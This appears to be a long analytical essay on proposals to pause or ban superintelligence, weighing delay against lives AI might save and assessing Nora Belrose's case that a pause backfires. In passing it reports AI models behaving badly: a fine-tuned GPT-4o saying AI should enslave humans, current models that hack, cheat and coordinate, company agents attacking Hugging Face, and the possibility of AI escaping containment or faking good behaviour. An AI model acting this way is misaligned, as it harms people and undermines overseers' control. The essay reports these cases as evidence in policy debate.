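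Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, has made the most developed argument for banning precursors to superintelligence. *A Narrow Path*, a plan he and several colleagues published in 2024, argues that nobody can predict which system will turn out to be superintelligent, or control it afterward. It therefore proposes that governments close off the routes to superintelligence for about 20 years, for example by forbidding AI that improves other AI or that can escape the environment its developers put it in. Miotti also wants more than one country to adopt such bans. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans while British lawmakers push for one in the UK.

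Miotti's argument explains why the list of traits is so broad. A law that catches dangerous systems early will sometimes flag harmless ones, and someone who expects extinction will accept many false alarms. But that doesn't justify a prison sentence for each one. A law could instead require developers to report a trait and stop until inspectors had examined the system, and reserve prison for those who concealed it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about superintelligence, credited the sponsors with taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

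### Casar's narrower proposal

In early November Casar posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors that then do the same. A few days later he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on RSI would be an important priority in the next Congress, and that some Republicans might support it. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the Act, which isn't much help because the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears in it only once, without a definition.

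It should still be easier to define than superintelligence. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, but he considers a fully closed loop a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. He draws distinctions that the Act blurs. A company can delegate a task to AI without automating it, automate every task without automating the whole process, and automate the process without speeding up progress. He expects people to remain essential for the work between tasks, which is hard to specify, and he thinks their involvement helps them stay in control.

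The Act's research trait applies at the near end of that scale, where Anthropic and OpenAI already are. A skinny bill could apply at the far end. It might, for instance, bar companies from letting AI systems choose, run and approve the training of their own successors without a named person's consent to each run. Because such a rule concerns what a company does, a court could check records and signatures instead of guessing at a model's hidden capacities. The rule would not affect AlphaFold or the drug program, and would apply to only a few companies.

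The named person is the weak point, because someone who approves 40 training decisions an hour, written by a model she no longer understands, is giving only formal consent. Legislators could require her to be able to explain each decision, but they would again have to judge matters of degree. By one measure, the share of Anthropic's research that AI does rose 26-fold in five months, so AI could go from helping with research to fully automating it while a committee was still discussing where to draw the line. A skinny ban would also not stop people from building a superintelligence in the ordinary way, though it might give them more time to see one coming.

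### What a failed bill can change

Nobody has stopped a training run because of the Act. If only binding law counts as action, the Act's record supports the objection that talk of halting AI produces no action.

There is some written evidence that these bills influenced one another. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Its accompanying summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement. Six months later he proposed banning superintelligence, and within another two months Casar was looking for a smaller version that Republicans might vote for. According to the sponsors' summary, the ban also covers any system that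 someone could "easily" modify to reach human level, a phrase Hawley had used a year earlier in a bill that also had not passed.

Other causes contributed. The Hugging Face attack, which Sanders cited when he announced the bill, alarmed people who had never read an open letter, and METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration the day before Casar's post. Other members of Congress introduced a milder, bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on the same day as the Sanders and Casar bill, so they are very unlikely to have been reacting to its text. Axios judged that even if the Sanders and Casar bill failed, it showed that Sanders believed there was an audience for much more aggressive policy.

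California offers a better test because the sequence has finished there. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic risks, keep the ability to shut them down, and face lawsuits if they were careless. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then introduced SB 53, which dropped most of those requirements and made large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it a year to the day after the veto. The failed bill did lead to a law, but a much weaker one that lets every company keep training.

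## What a year of delay would cost

The public loses almost no benefits under California's SB 53, but it might lose a great deal under a law that stopped companies from training new models. Roughly 60 million people die each year, mostly of disease, and if advanced AI could save them, each year of waiting would let more people die than the First World War killed. Ray Kurzweil mentioned the benefits to medicine when he explained why he wouldn't sign the 2023 letter, but he didn't try to weigh them against the danger. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to worry about AI, and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, have since tried to do so.

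### The break-even point

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent all these deaths, and that every life counts the same. A year's delay would then mean 60 million deaths and extinction would mean 8 billion, so the delay breaks even if it cuts the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.25%. Waiting is worthwhile if a year of safety research would cut the risk by more than that. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the delay would mean 6 million deaths and would break even if it cut the risk by 0.075 points.

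This counts an 80-year-old's death from heart disease the same as a child's death in a catastrophe. If the 80-year-old would otherwise have lived another ten years, and the average person would lose 40 to extinction, then counting years instead of lives lowers 0.75 to about 0.2. But if AI could also stop people from aging, the 80-year-old would lose as much as anyone else, and the figure would go back up. So the figure depends heavily on whether AI would cure aging or only some of the diseases that come with it.

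AI can't hurry a five-year clinical trial, but if every cure takes ten years from the day the AI is ready, delaying the AI by a year still makes every cure a year late. The cures would be delayed by less than a year only if researchers could use the extra time to get ahead, for example by collecting data that the AI would need anyway.

Counting future generations changes the result far more. Extinction would prevent them from existing, whereas a year's delay would hardly affect them. If 100 billion people are still to be born, roughly the number who have ever lived, extinction would take 108 billion present and future lives, and a year's delay would break even if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.06 percentage points. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 100 million births a year, the delay would be worth it for a cut in risk of less than one in a million.

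Somebody who gives future people equal weight should therefore wait for almost any gain in safety, unless waiting is itself dangerous. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a nuclear war or an engineered plague wipes out humanity, and that a well-behaved superintelligence would prevent it. A year's delay is then worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, studied this trade-off and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could become "a rational gamble for humanity". People who care only about their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

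### Bostrom's case for hurrying

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being mortality. He considers only people alive now and leaves future generations for another paper.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a superintelligence that went well would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries die each year, and people who kept that death rate forever would live another 1,400 years on average. Suppose the choice is between building superintelligence today and never building it, with a chance x that building it kills everyone. Building it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means any x below 97%.

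Few people would take that bet, and Bostrom doesn't say they should. He goes on to ask how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk over time. In this model people die at a rate m₀ before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5% a year) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). The risk of extinction starts at p and shrinks at a rate r. The launch date that gives people the longest expected lives is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

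years from now, or immediately if t is negative. This is the break-even rule again: keep waiting as long as the risk falls each year by more than the share of people whom a launch would have saved. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, r is 0.105 and t is about eight months. At that point there is still a 19% chance that everyone dies. These are some of Bostrom's other results:

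| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

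The top row looks mad, but it follows from the assumptions. If researchers are learning nothing, waiting only means more funerals.

Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to examine. In one version of the model, the risk shrinks at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after the system is finished, by 25% over the next year, and then by 5% a year. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and ends with the risk at about 26%. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should hurry until they have the system and then wait a little before releasing it. So even the best-known argument for haste includes a short pause, which begins when the dangerous system already exists.

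A few assumptions do most of the work here. The table below starts from the eight-month case and changes one thing at a time:

| Change to the assumptions | Best wait | Risk of extinction at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 19% |
| People value each later year of life 3% less than the one before | 2.6 years | 15% |
| 1% of people die each year before launch, instead of 2.5% | Nearly 9 years | 8% |
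| Success adds 20 years to the average life, instead of 1,360 | 11 years | 6% |
| People give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations | 11 years | 6% |

The death rate is the least obvious of these. Bostrom sets it at 2.5% a year, so a year's delay would kill 200 million people, more than three times as many as actually die in a year. He needs a rate that high because he keeps it constant and wants people to have 40 years left on average. In reality few people die young, and the rate rises with age. Among people alive today it is about 0.75%, and in ten years it will probably still be around 1%. The model therefore greatly overstates how many people a short delay would kill.

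The last row comes from a reader who reran the model in a comment on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. People who made that sacrifice would still expect to live another 1,008 years instead of 1,120. Another commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom had told a different critic that he wouldn't defend his focus on existing people as the correct view overall, only as a possible part of a better one. Exploring part of a view is a good reason to write a philosophy paper, but it means the eight months shouldn't be quoted as advice.

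### Jones on wealth and survival

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with money. In his first model, each year that people use advanced AI makes them about 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of extinction, a number he calls "completely made up". They should go on using it until

v(c) = g/δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life compared with what a person consumes in a year. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v(c) is now around 6. With g/δ at 10, people should use the AI until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption.

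How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money falls. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, they should use it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. Jones prefers to assume a limit to how good money can make life. With a common setting in economics (γ = 2, where a higher γ means that the benefit of extra money falls faster), people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk, or never start if the yearly risk is 2%.

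Jones's second model has a single gamble, like Bostrom's. Without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. AI raises growth to 10%, or makes everyone infinitely rich at once, and may also halve the death rate. The table gives the largest risk of extinction that is worth taking:

| How fast money loses its appeal | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite wealth and half the deaths |
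|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 5% | 7% | 29% | 30% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 2% | 3% | 27% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but halving the death rate justifies a large one. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", so the benefit of living longer doesn't shrink as people get richer. His answer, like Bostrom's, therefore depends mainly on how much longer AI would let people live, and anyone who expects AI to bring mainly faster growth should accept very little risk.

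The percentages in the table compare having AI now with never having it, and delaying a year gives up much less than never having AI. With γ = 2, a starting risk of 10%, an AI that would halve the death rate, and Jones's other numbers, waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about half a percentage point. If AI would only make people richer and the risk starts at 2%, a cut of less than 0.2 points is enough. So a person who would accept a 29% risk rather than never have AI should still wait a year to get the risk from 10% down to 9.5%. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added the option of a pause to his model and, after correcting an error in the code, found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

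Jones also finds that giving future generations more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI brings only infinite wealth, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate. It rises in the second case because a society that never builds AI leaves every later generation with shorter lives. This is an argument against a permanent ban but not against a pause, since someone born in 2100 will get the longer life whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2031.

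### Amodei's forecast and the evidence so far

The best-known forecast of longer lives comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In an October 2024 essay, quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, counting from the arrival of "powerful AI", which didn't exist yet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", or between 2031 and 2036.

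He has personal reasons to care about delay. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within three or four years, according to Fortune (2025). If that treatment had taken another year to arrive, more families would have lost someone to the same illness.

AI has already done a lot for biology. In 2021 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shape of nearly every protein in the human body, and biologists now use such predictions to design drugs. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* explains that predicting protein shapes suited AI so well because biologists had spent decades building a large, clean database of them and knew how to check the answers. They have nothing comparable for cancer, which is more than 200 different diseases.

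Doctors have measured some benefits to patients too. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29% more cancers than those who didn't, and had 44% less reading to do. Some evidence on drugs is also promising. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial that *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out slightly more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out slightly less. But the trial had only 71 patients, split into four groups. Webull reports that researchers at Penn Medicine used AI to cut the search for a cancer target from months or years to a few weeks, though they have tested the resulting therapy only in mice.

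No AI-discovered drug has full approval in the United States. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists zasocitinib as the closest, with a decision due in early 2027, but whether AI discovered it is disputed because its developers relied partly on physics-based simulations. According to the tracker, about 70% of drugs usually pass the first phase of human trials, 33% of those pass the second, and 25% to 30% of those pass the third, so only 6% or 7% pass all three. The three phases together take about two to seven years, so a drug that enters trials in 2027 might finish them in 2029 or in 2034.

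AI could improve those odds by choosing better drugs. But Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development, told Transformer that a better drug doesn't take less time to test. Doctors who want to know whether patients survive for five years have to wait five years. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company that works on aging, has the same trouble with experiments on how long primates live.

The lack of an approved drug is only weak evidence against Amodei, because he was predicting what much stronger models would do, and a drug designed in 2023 would barely have had time to finish its trials. The evidence so far supports the more modest claim that AI speeds up the early stages of research and helps doctors find disease. For most major diseases to have cures by 2036, hundreds of drugs would have to enter trials in the next few years and do far better than drugs normally do. Amodei concedes that AI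 companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises" (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*) and sees only "early glimmers" in biology.

If AI prevented a tenth of deaths by the mid-2030s, that would be one of the greatest achievements in medical history, and a year's delay would still break even at 0.075 points. The higher figure of 0.75 applies only if AI cures practically everything, including old age.

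### Which benefits would survive a halt

A ban on superintelligence alone would leave much of this in place. AlphaFold and the software that reads mammograms are nowhere near superintelligent, and today's chatbots could go on helping researchers write code and plan experiments. The deaths to count against the ban are therefore those that superintelligence would prevent and lesser AI would not. Bostrom doubts that lesser AI will reduce death rates quickly, and he may well be right, in which case there would be more of these deaths.

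Better medicine would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people alive today would live to see it. He told a commenter that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the optimal delay. People who favour a halt therefore have good reason to spend heavily on medical research while the halt lasts.

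Critics of the 2023 letter at the R Street Institute and elsewhere warned that a pause might mean "delaying and foregoing" medical advances. If a pause only delays a benefit, someone who gets a better job or cheaper power a year late loses one year of it. Only people who die in the meantime forgo it entirely, which is why both calculations depend so much on deaths.

### Who gains and who takes the risk

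Individual risks differ widely from the average over 8 billion people. An 85-year-old American has roughly a 9% chance of dying within a year, and a ten-year-old about 0.01%. If AI would save both and each cared only about surviving, the 85-year-old should agree to wait a year only if that cut the risk of extinction by about nine percentage points, while the child should agree for a cut of about 0.01 points. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and may not live to see it otherwise. If society gives priority to the worst off, their interest in having it sooner is a reason to hurry.

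His argument depends on the worst off getting the treatments. Effective drug combinations for HIV reached patients in rich countries in 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 of the more than four million people who needed them in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them. Extinction would reach everybody at once, so a farmer in Malawi would bear the full risk from the first day but might wait years for the benefit, while the owners of AI companies would be among the first to benefit.

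The farmer also hasn't agreed to any of this. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Haggstrom accepts in *Full speed ahead!* that requiring everyone's permission would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Bostrom told another critic that one can work out the consequences of a choice regardless of who makes it. That is true, but it weakens his comparison with surgery, because a patient decides about his own operation and nobody else dies if it fails.

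Governments that imposed a halt wouldn't have everyone's consent either, and people with terminal illnesses might object strongly. But voters can reverse a halt, unlike extinction, though some opponents fear that a halt would become permanent. Polls so far suggest that most Americans would rather go slowly, but pollsters didn't ask respondents to consider the possibility of living for 1,400 years.

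Emma Pierson, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. She wrote that she would wait "a little longer for a cure", even if she lost her fertility as a result, so that people could approach AI more carefully. Amodei, who expects the cures soon, now thinks that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Even if AI would end all deaths, about 120 million people would die during a two-year delay, so the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by 1.5 percentage points.

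## Nora Belrose's argument that a pause would raise the risk

Weighing 120 million deaths against a lower risk of extinction makes sense only if waiting lowers that risk. Nora Belrose, who then led research on the inner workings of AI models at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, argued in September 2023 that a pause would raise it. Her essay, "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire", appeared in the same online debate as Matthew Barnett's warning about an indefinite pause. According to *Pause For Thought*, hers was the only contribution that got the participants arguing with one another.

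Belrose began by observing that engineers almost never get a complicated system right the first time. They build something, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. She thought a pause would disrupt this process because safety researchers would have only weak models to study, AI would leap forward when the pause ended, and the least careful developers would carry on in secret or abroad. She had in mind the pause she thought governments would actually adopt, which would cover some Western countries and would not restrict chip makers.

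She also opposed a worldwide pause, because the body enforcing it might become a permanent tyranny. The neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak made a similar objection in November 2026, after Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, quotes Hodak as saying that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Scott Alexander, who wrote *Pause For Thought*, considers this worry silly. He thinks global treaties fail by going unsigned or being ineffective, and that voters would turn against a ban once it interfered with their laptops. If he is right, a pause is unlikely to lead to tyranny but could easily collapse, which Belrose also feared.

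### Safety research without strong models

A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have limited alignment researchers to testing their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. Belrose thought researchers had little left to learn from GPT-4. OpenAI had already trained it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and she found it hard to imagine how it could be much better aligned. Users could still trick it into saying harmful things, but she didn't count this as a failure of alignment, because even the best humans can be manipulated.

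Belrose's evidence was the period before 2020, which she regarded as an accidental pause. Researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they wrote theory and argued about philosophy. She thought that most of this work, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, had aged badly and had left people with misleading ideas. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom got some things right and even described roughly the direction later research took. The comparison is also rather weak because very few people worked on alignment in those years, which might explain the lack of results just as well as the lack of models does.

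Researchers have since learned more from modest models than Belrose expected. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers found a weaker version of the effect in an open model that took much less computation to train than GPT-4. Retraining that model on 6,000 short examples takes very roughly 10^18 operations, a ten-thousandth of what the MIRI treaty would let anybody use without permission.

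Belrose is more convincing about bureaucracy. She predicted that safety researchers would need official approval for their experiments, because safety work often makes models more capable too, and that getting approval would slow them down a lot. The American pathogen rules of 2026 similarly held up research on tuberculosis. Anyone drafting a halt would have to exempt safety research explicitly and stop companies from relabelling their ordinary research as safety work.

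Amodei agrees with Belrose that a pause made little sense in 2023. His reason is that the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

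That largely reverses the objection. A pause would limit researchers to existing models. In 2023 that would have meant GPT-4, but today it would include models that hack, cheat and organise themselves into groups. Belrose could reply that the next generation may have problems that don't show up in this one. That is a good reason to pause later, and Alexander (2026) makes this point in *Against SURA* about laboratories with a lead of a few months. He wants them to use that lead at the last possible moment, when they can study AI that is almost superintelligent.

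People who wait for the best moment to pause may not recognise it. Paul Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board. In an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said he sees a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). At those odds, pausing a year too early looks like a smaller mistake than pausing too late.

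### What the extra time is for

Carlsmith distinguishes three things developers need: restraint, progress on safety, and the ability to judge how risky a given step is. A pause supplies only restraint, so it helps only if people use it to get better at the other two.

Dwarkesh Patel raised this problem in September 2026, when Bernie Sanders quoted him in a post demanding an immediate pause. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports his reply that pausing right away would increase the risk of an AI takeover, and that anyone who wants a pause should have a clear story about its purpose ("Pause to do what?"). He would support a pause to ensure that the AIs about to start an intelligence explosion were well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors. Presumably he would delay the pause because models that can't yet align their successors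 would leave most of the work to human researchers.

Christiano gave the most concrete answer. He told Patel that laboratories should pause further work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and the laboratory could no longer slow down even if it saw its models going wrong. A pause for this purpose has a fairly natural end, since a company can test its security by hiring people to try to break in.

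Alignment research has no clear end point. Christiano expects better graders, and fixes for the ways models cheat on their tests, to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI models will work out the rest themselves during the intelligence explosion. *We're not ready*, an essay that supports a global pause in principle, says the work needed includes information security and breakthroughs in alignment. It warns that security could take years and that even decades might not be enough for everything.

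Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, would also use the time for diplomacy. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Such a deal might allow a long global pause, for which Alexander mentions research on alignment and on ways to make people more intelligent.

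These people disagree most about how long the work would take. Amodei thinks a year or two could reduce the risk greatly, whereas Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. A longer delay has to reduce the risk by more to break even. If AI would end all deaths, a two-year delay has to cut the risk of extinction by 1.5 percentage points, and a ten-year delay by about 7.5. Someone who starts from a risk of 5% could therefore accept a two-year delay but not a ten-year one, at least if he counts only people alive today.

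### Compute overhang

Belrose thought that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden leaps in capability, because nobody would have time to notice a problem and fix it. A pause could cause such a leap through compute overhang, in which chips pile up during the pause and companies can suddenly use them all when it ends.

Suppose the largest training runs would have grown fourfold a year without a pause. After a two-year pause, a company could then go straight to a run 16 times the size of its last one, and researchers would never have seen the models in between, with two, four or eight times the training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the actual growth since 2020 at fivefold a year, which would make the jump 25-fold.

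Better methods would add to this. If researchers kept halving the computing power needed every eight months, they would gain another factor of eight in two years. Even with the fourfold figure, the first model after the pause would then be about as good as one trained with the old methods and 128 times the computing power. Researchers would probably gain less than a factor of eight from better methods, because they need large experiments to find out which methods work.

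Belrose's own figures were much less dramatic. She assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, growing 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. At that rate, a two-year pause would produce only a 1.7-fold overhang. Chips have improved faster lately, by 49% a year according to Epoch AI, but that would still produce only a 2.2-fold overhang. Most of the growth in training runs comes from higher spending, so the size of the overhang depends on whether companies keep buying chips while they can't use them to train better models. They would have some reason to, since the same chips run existing models for paying customers.

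Governments could shrink the overhang by limiting chip production. The table assumes that sales start from their recent level and that old chips keep working:

| Chip sales during a two-year pause | Growth in the world's AI computing power |
|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 6- to 7-fold |
| Stay where they were on the first day | About 3-fold |
| Stop | None |

Even in the bottom row, a company could train a larger model by taking over chips that others had been using. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers together had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. A company could also devote more of its own chips to a single run. So stopping the factories makes the jump much smaller but doesn't quite eliminate it.

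Belrose thought politicians would find hardware much harder to restrict than software, because people use the same chips for so many other things. That looks less certain now, because the MIRI treaty would track every AI chip from the factory and Sanders's bill of March 2026 would stop new data center construction. But neither is in force, and the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill applies to training.

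The other remedy is to restart gradually. If regulators let the limit rise fourfold a year from its old level, there would be no jump, and companies would stay two years behind where they would have been. If the limit doubled every three months, companies would catch up after two years. No model would have more than twice the training compute of the one before, but progress would be twice as fast as usual until then. Belrose doubted that governments would lift a pause this gradually. She expected pressure to lift it all at once as countries outside the pause caught up.

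AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* similarly concludes that a limit leads to faster progress later only if people suddenly lift or evade it and if progress can largely catch up to where it would have been. Progress probably can catch up after a short, narrow pause. Lifland's group modelled a six-week delay to a pretraining run while other research continued, and found that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer. Progress would still make up nearly all the lost time, so such a pause would do very little good or harm.

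There is little historical evidence to draw on. Treaties restricted the building of warships between the world wars, and a participant in the discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked at the total tonnage of the great powers' navies to see whether they rushed to catch up afterwards. The figures seemed to show an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but for no other great power. So a backlog doesn't always lead to rapid catch-up, although AI companies might catch up faster than navies, because a battleship takes years to build and a company with idle chips could start training the day a pause ended.

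Some of the effect would appear during a pause. Belrose pointed out that existing models get better when they can try many ideas and check their own work, and that more chips make this cheaper. The success of reasoning models soon showed that she was right.

### Whether development would start again

In November 2026, a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong made nearly the opposite complaint in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026). wolajacy argues that progress depends on better chips and rapidly growing investment, and that investment depends on momentum. Because investors are easily scared off, a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period in which nobody wants to pay for AI, and progress would then come only from the slow improvement of chips. wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate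 risk of extinction.

The worry that a pause would cause an AI winter conflicts with the worry about overhang. If investors flee during a pause, companies will buy few chips, and capabilities won't leap when it ends. If investors stay and companies keep buying chips, the leap may be large, but there would be no winter. Opponents of a pause can reasonably say they don't know which would happen, but they can't count both dangers in full.

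An AI winter might also be shorter than the name suggests. If budgets merely stopped growing, chips that improved by 49% a year would take about seven years to deliver the 16-fold increase that companies would otherwise have reached in two. If budgets also fell by 90%, it would take about six more years, for a total of 13 before counting any progress in algorithms. By the break-even rule, the extra 11 years would be worth it if they cut the risk by about eight percentage points, or by 0.8 points if AI would prevent only 10% of deaths. The delay would be a serious loss but not a permanent one, since AI funding recovered after collapsing in the 1970s and again around 1990.

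Three weeks earlier, Katja Grace, who wrote about Asilomar and other cases of restraint, had argued against worrying about a permanent stop. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares people who have this worry to a man on fire who doesn't want anyone to put him out in case he can never get warm again. She says people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so valuable. She also thinks it odd to run a huge risk now just to keep later generations from making the decision, as if they would be less able to make it.

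In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett lists halts that ended, such as those on recombinant DNA in 1974 and gain-of-function research in 2014, and others that may never end, such as those on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests. The gain-of-function example has become less reassuring since the American government adopted permanent restrictions in 2026. The lasting bans mostly cover things that few people want to buy. AI has many customers, who would press for an end to a halt. But American nuclear power also had customers, and it still stopped growing for decades.

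How much a permanent stop would matter depends on what the future looks like without AI. In 2023 Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he thought that without AI, people would more likely than not be dead or living in a badly decaying society within a century. He still favoured short, well-designed pauses, and he didn't expect any pause to last forever. When he set a forecasting tool to restrict developers' computing power as drastically as he could, its forecast for transformative AI moved only from 2040 to 2070.

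Grace's argument is stronger for a halt of a few years, but wolajacy's has more merit for a halt of several decades, because laws and institutions would form around the ban and the people who knew how to build frontier models would retire.

### Research that moves elsewhere

Belrose expected companies in pausing countries to train models illegally on rented computers abroad. The least safety-conscious researchers would take jobs with foreign laboratories, perhaps remotely, and foreign governments would use the pause to attract investment. The work would then continue under people who cared less about safety, and their progress would set a deadline for everyone else.

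Rentals were already a loophole in America's chip controls, and illegal training is mainly a problem of enforcement. But researchers who emigrate break no law. They still need chips, though, and control of those is becoming more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic are on track to have most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, according to *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the chip analyst. An American pause that covered both companies would affect a large share of frontier research, and researchers who left would struggle to find comparable equipment.

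A company that pauses can also give its researchers other work. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause in which a laboratory moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its rivals don't pause too. Having other work would keep many researchers from leaving, though those who most want to build the next model would presumably leave first.

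China is the harder case, because it has its own companies and researchers. *Pause For Thought* proposes that a country that is ahead pause for slightly less than its lead. If China is two years behind, America could pause for almost two years. But the MIRI researchers put the gap at about six months in 2025, and few safety researchers think they could finish in that time. Belrose's objection is therefore strong against a long American pause that China doesn't join, and much weaker against a short one. Continuing at full speed may not protect the lead, though, if Christiano is right that China could steal the results.

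Belrose also assumed that work in other countries would be less safe. She may be right, but the attack on Hugging Face came from a leading American company's agents.

### Belrose's premises three years later

Many of the replies to Belrose in 2023 were about whether good behaviour is evidence of alignment, and neither side convinced the other. She thought that developers' success in making chatbots polite and helpful showed that alignment was going well. Critics such as Steven Byrnes answered that a model with quite different goals might behave well only because people had power over it.

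The evidence since then is mixed. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) covers a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is more likely than not, and the more sceptical Ege Erdil. They debate how much comfort to take from the fact that current AIs are mostly what Dwarkesh Patel calls "pretty nice". Belrose deserves some credit for this, since many people had expected models to misunderstand human wishes badly.

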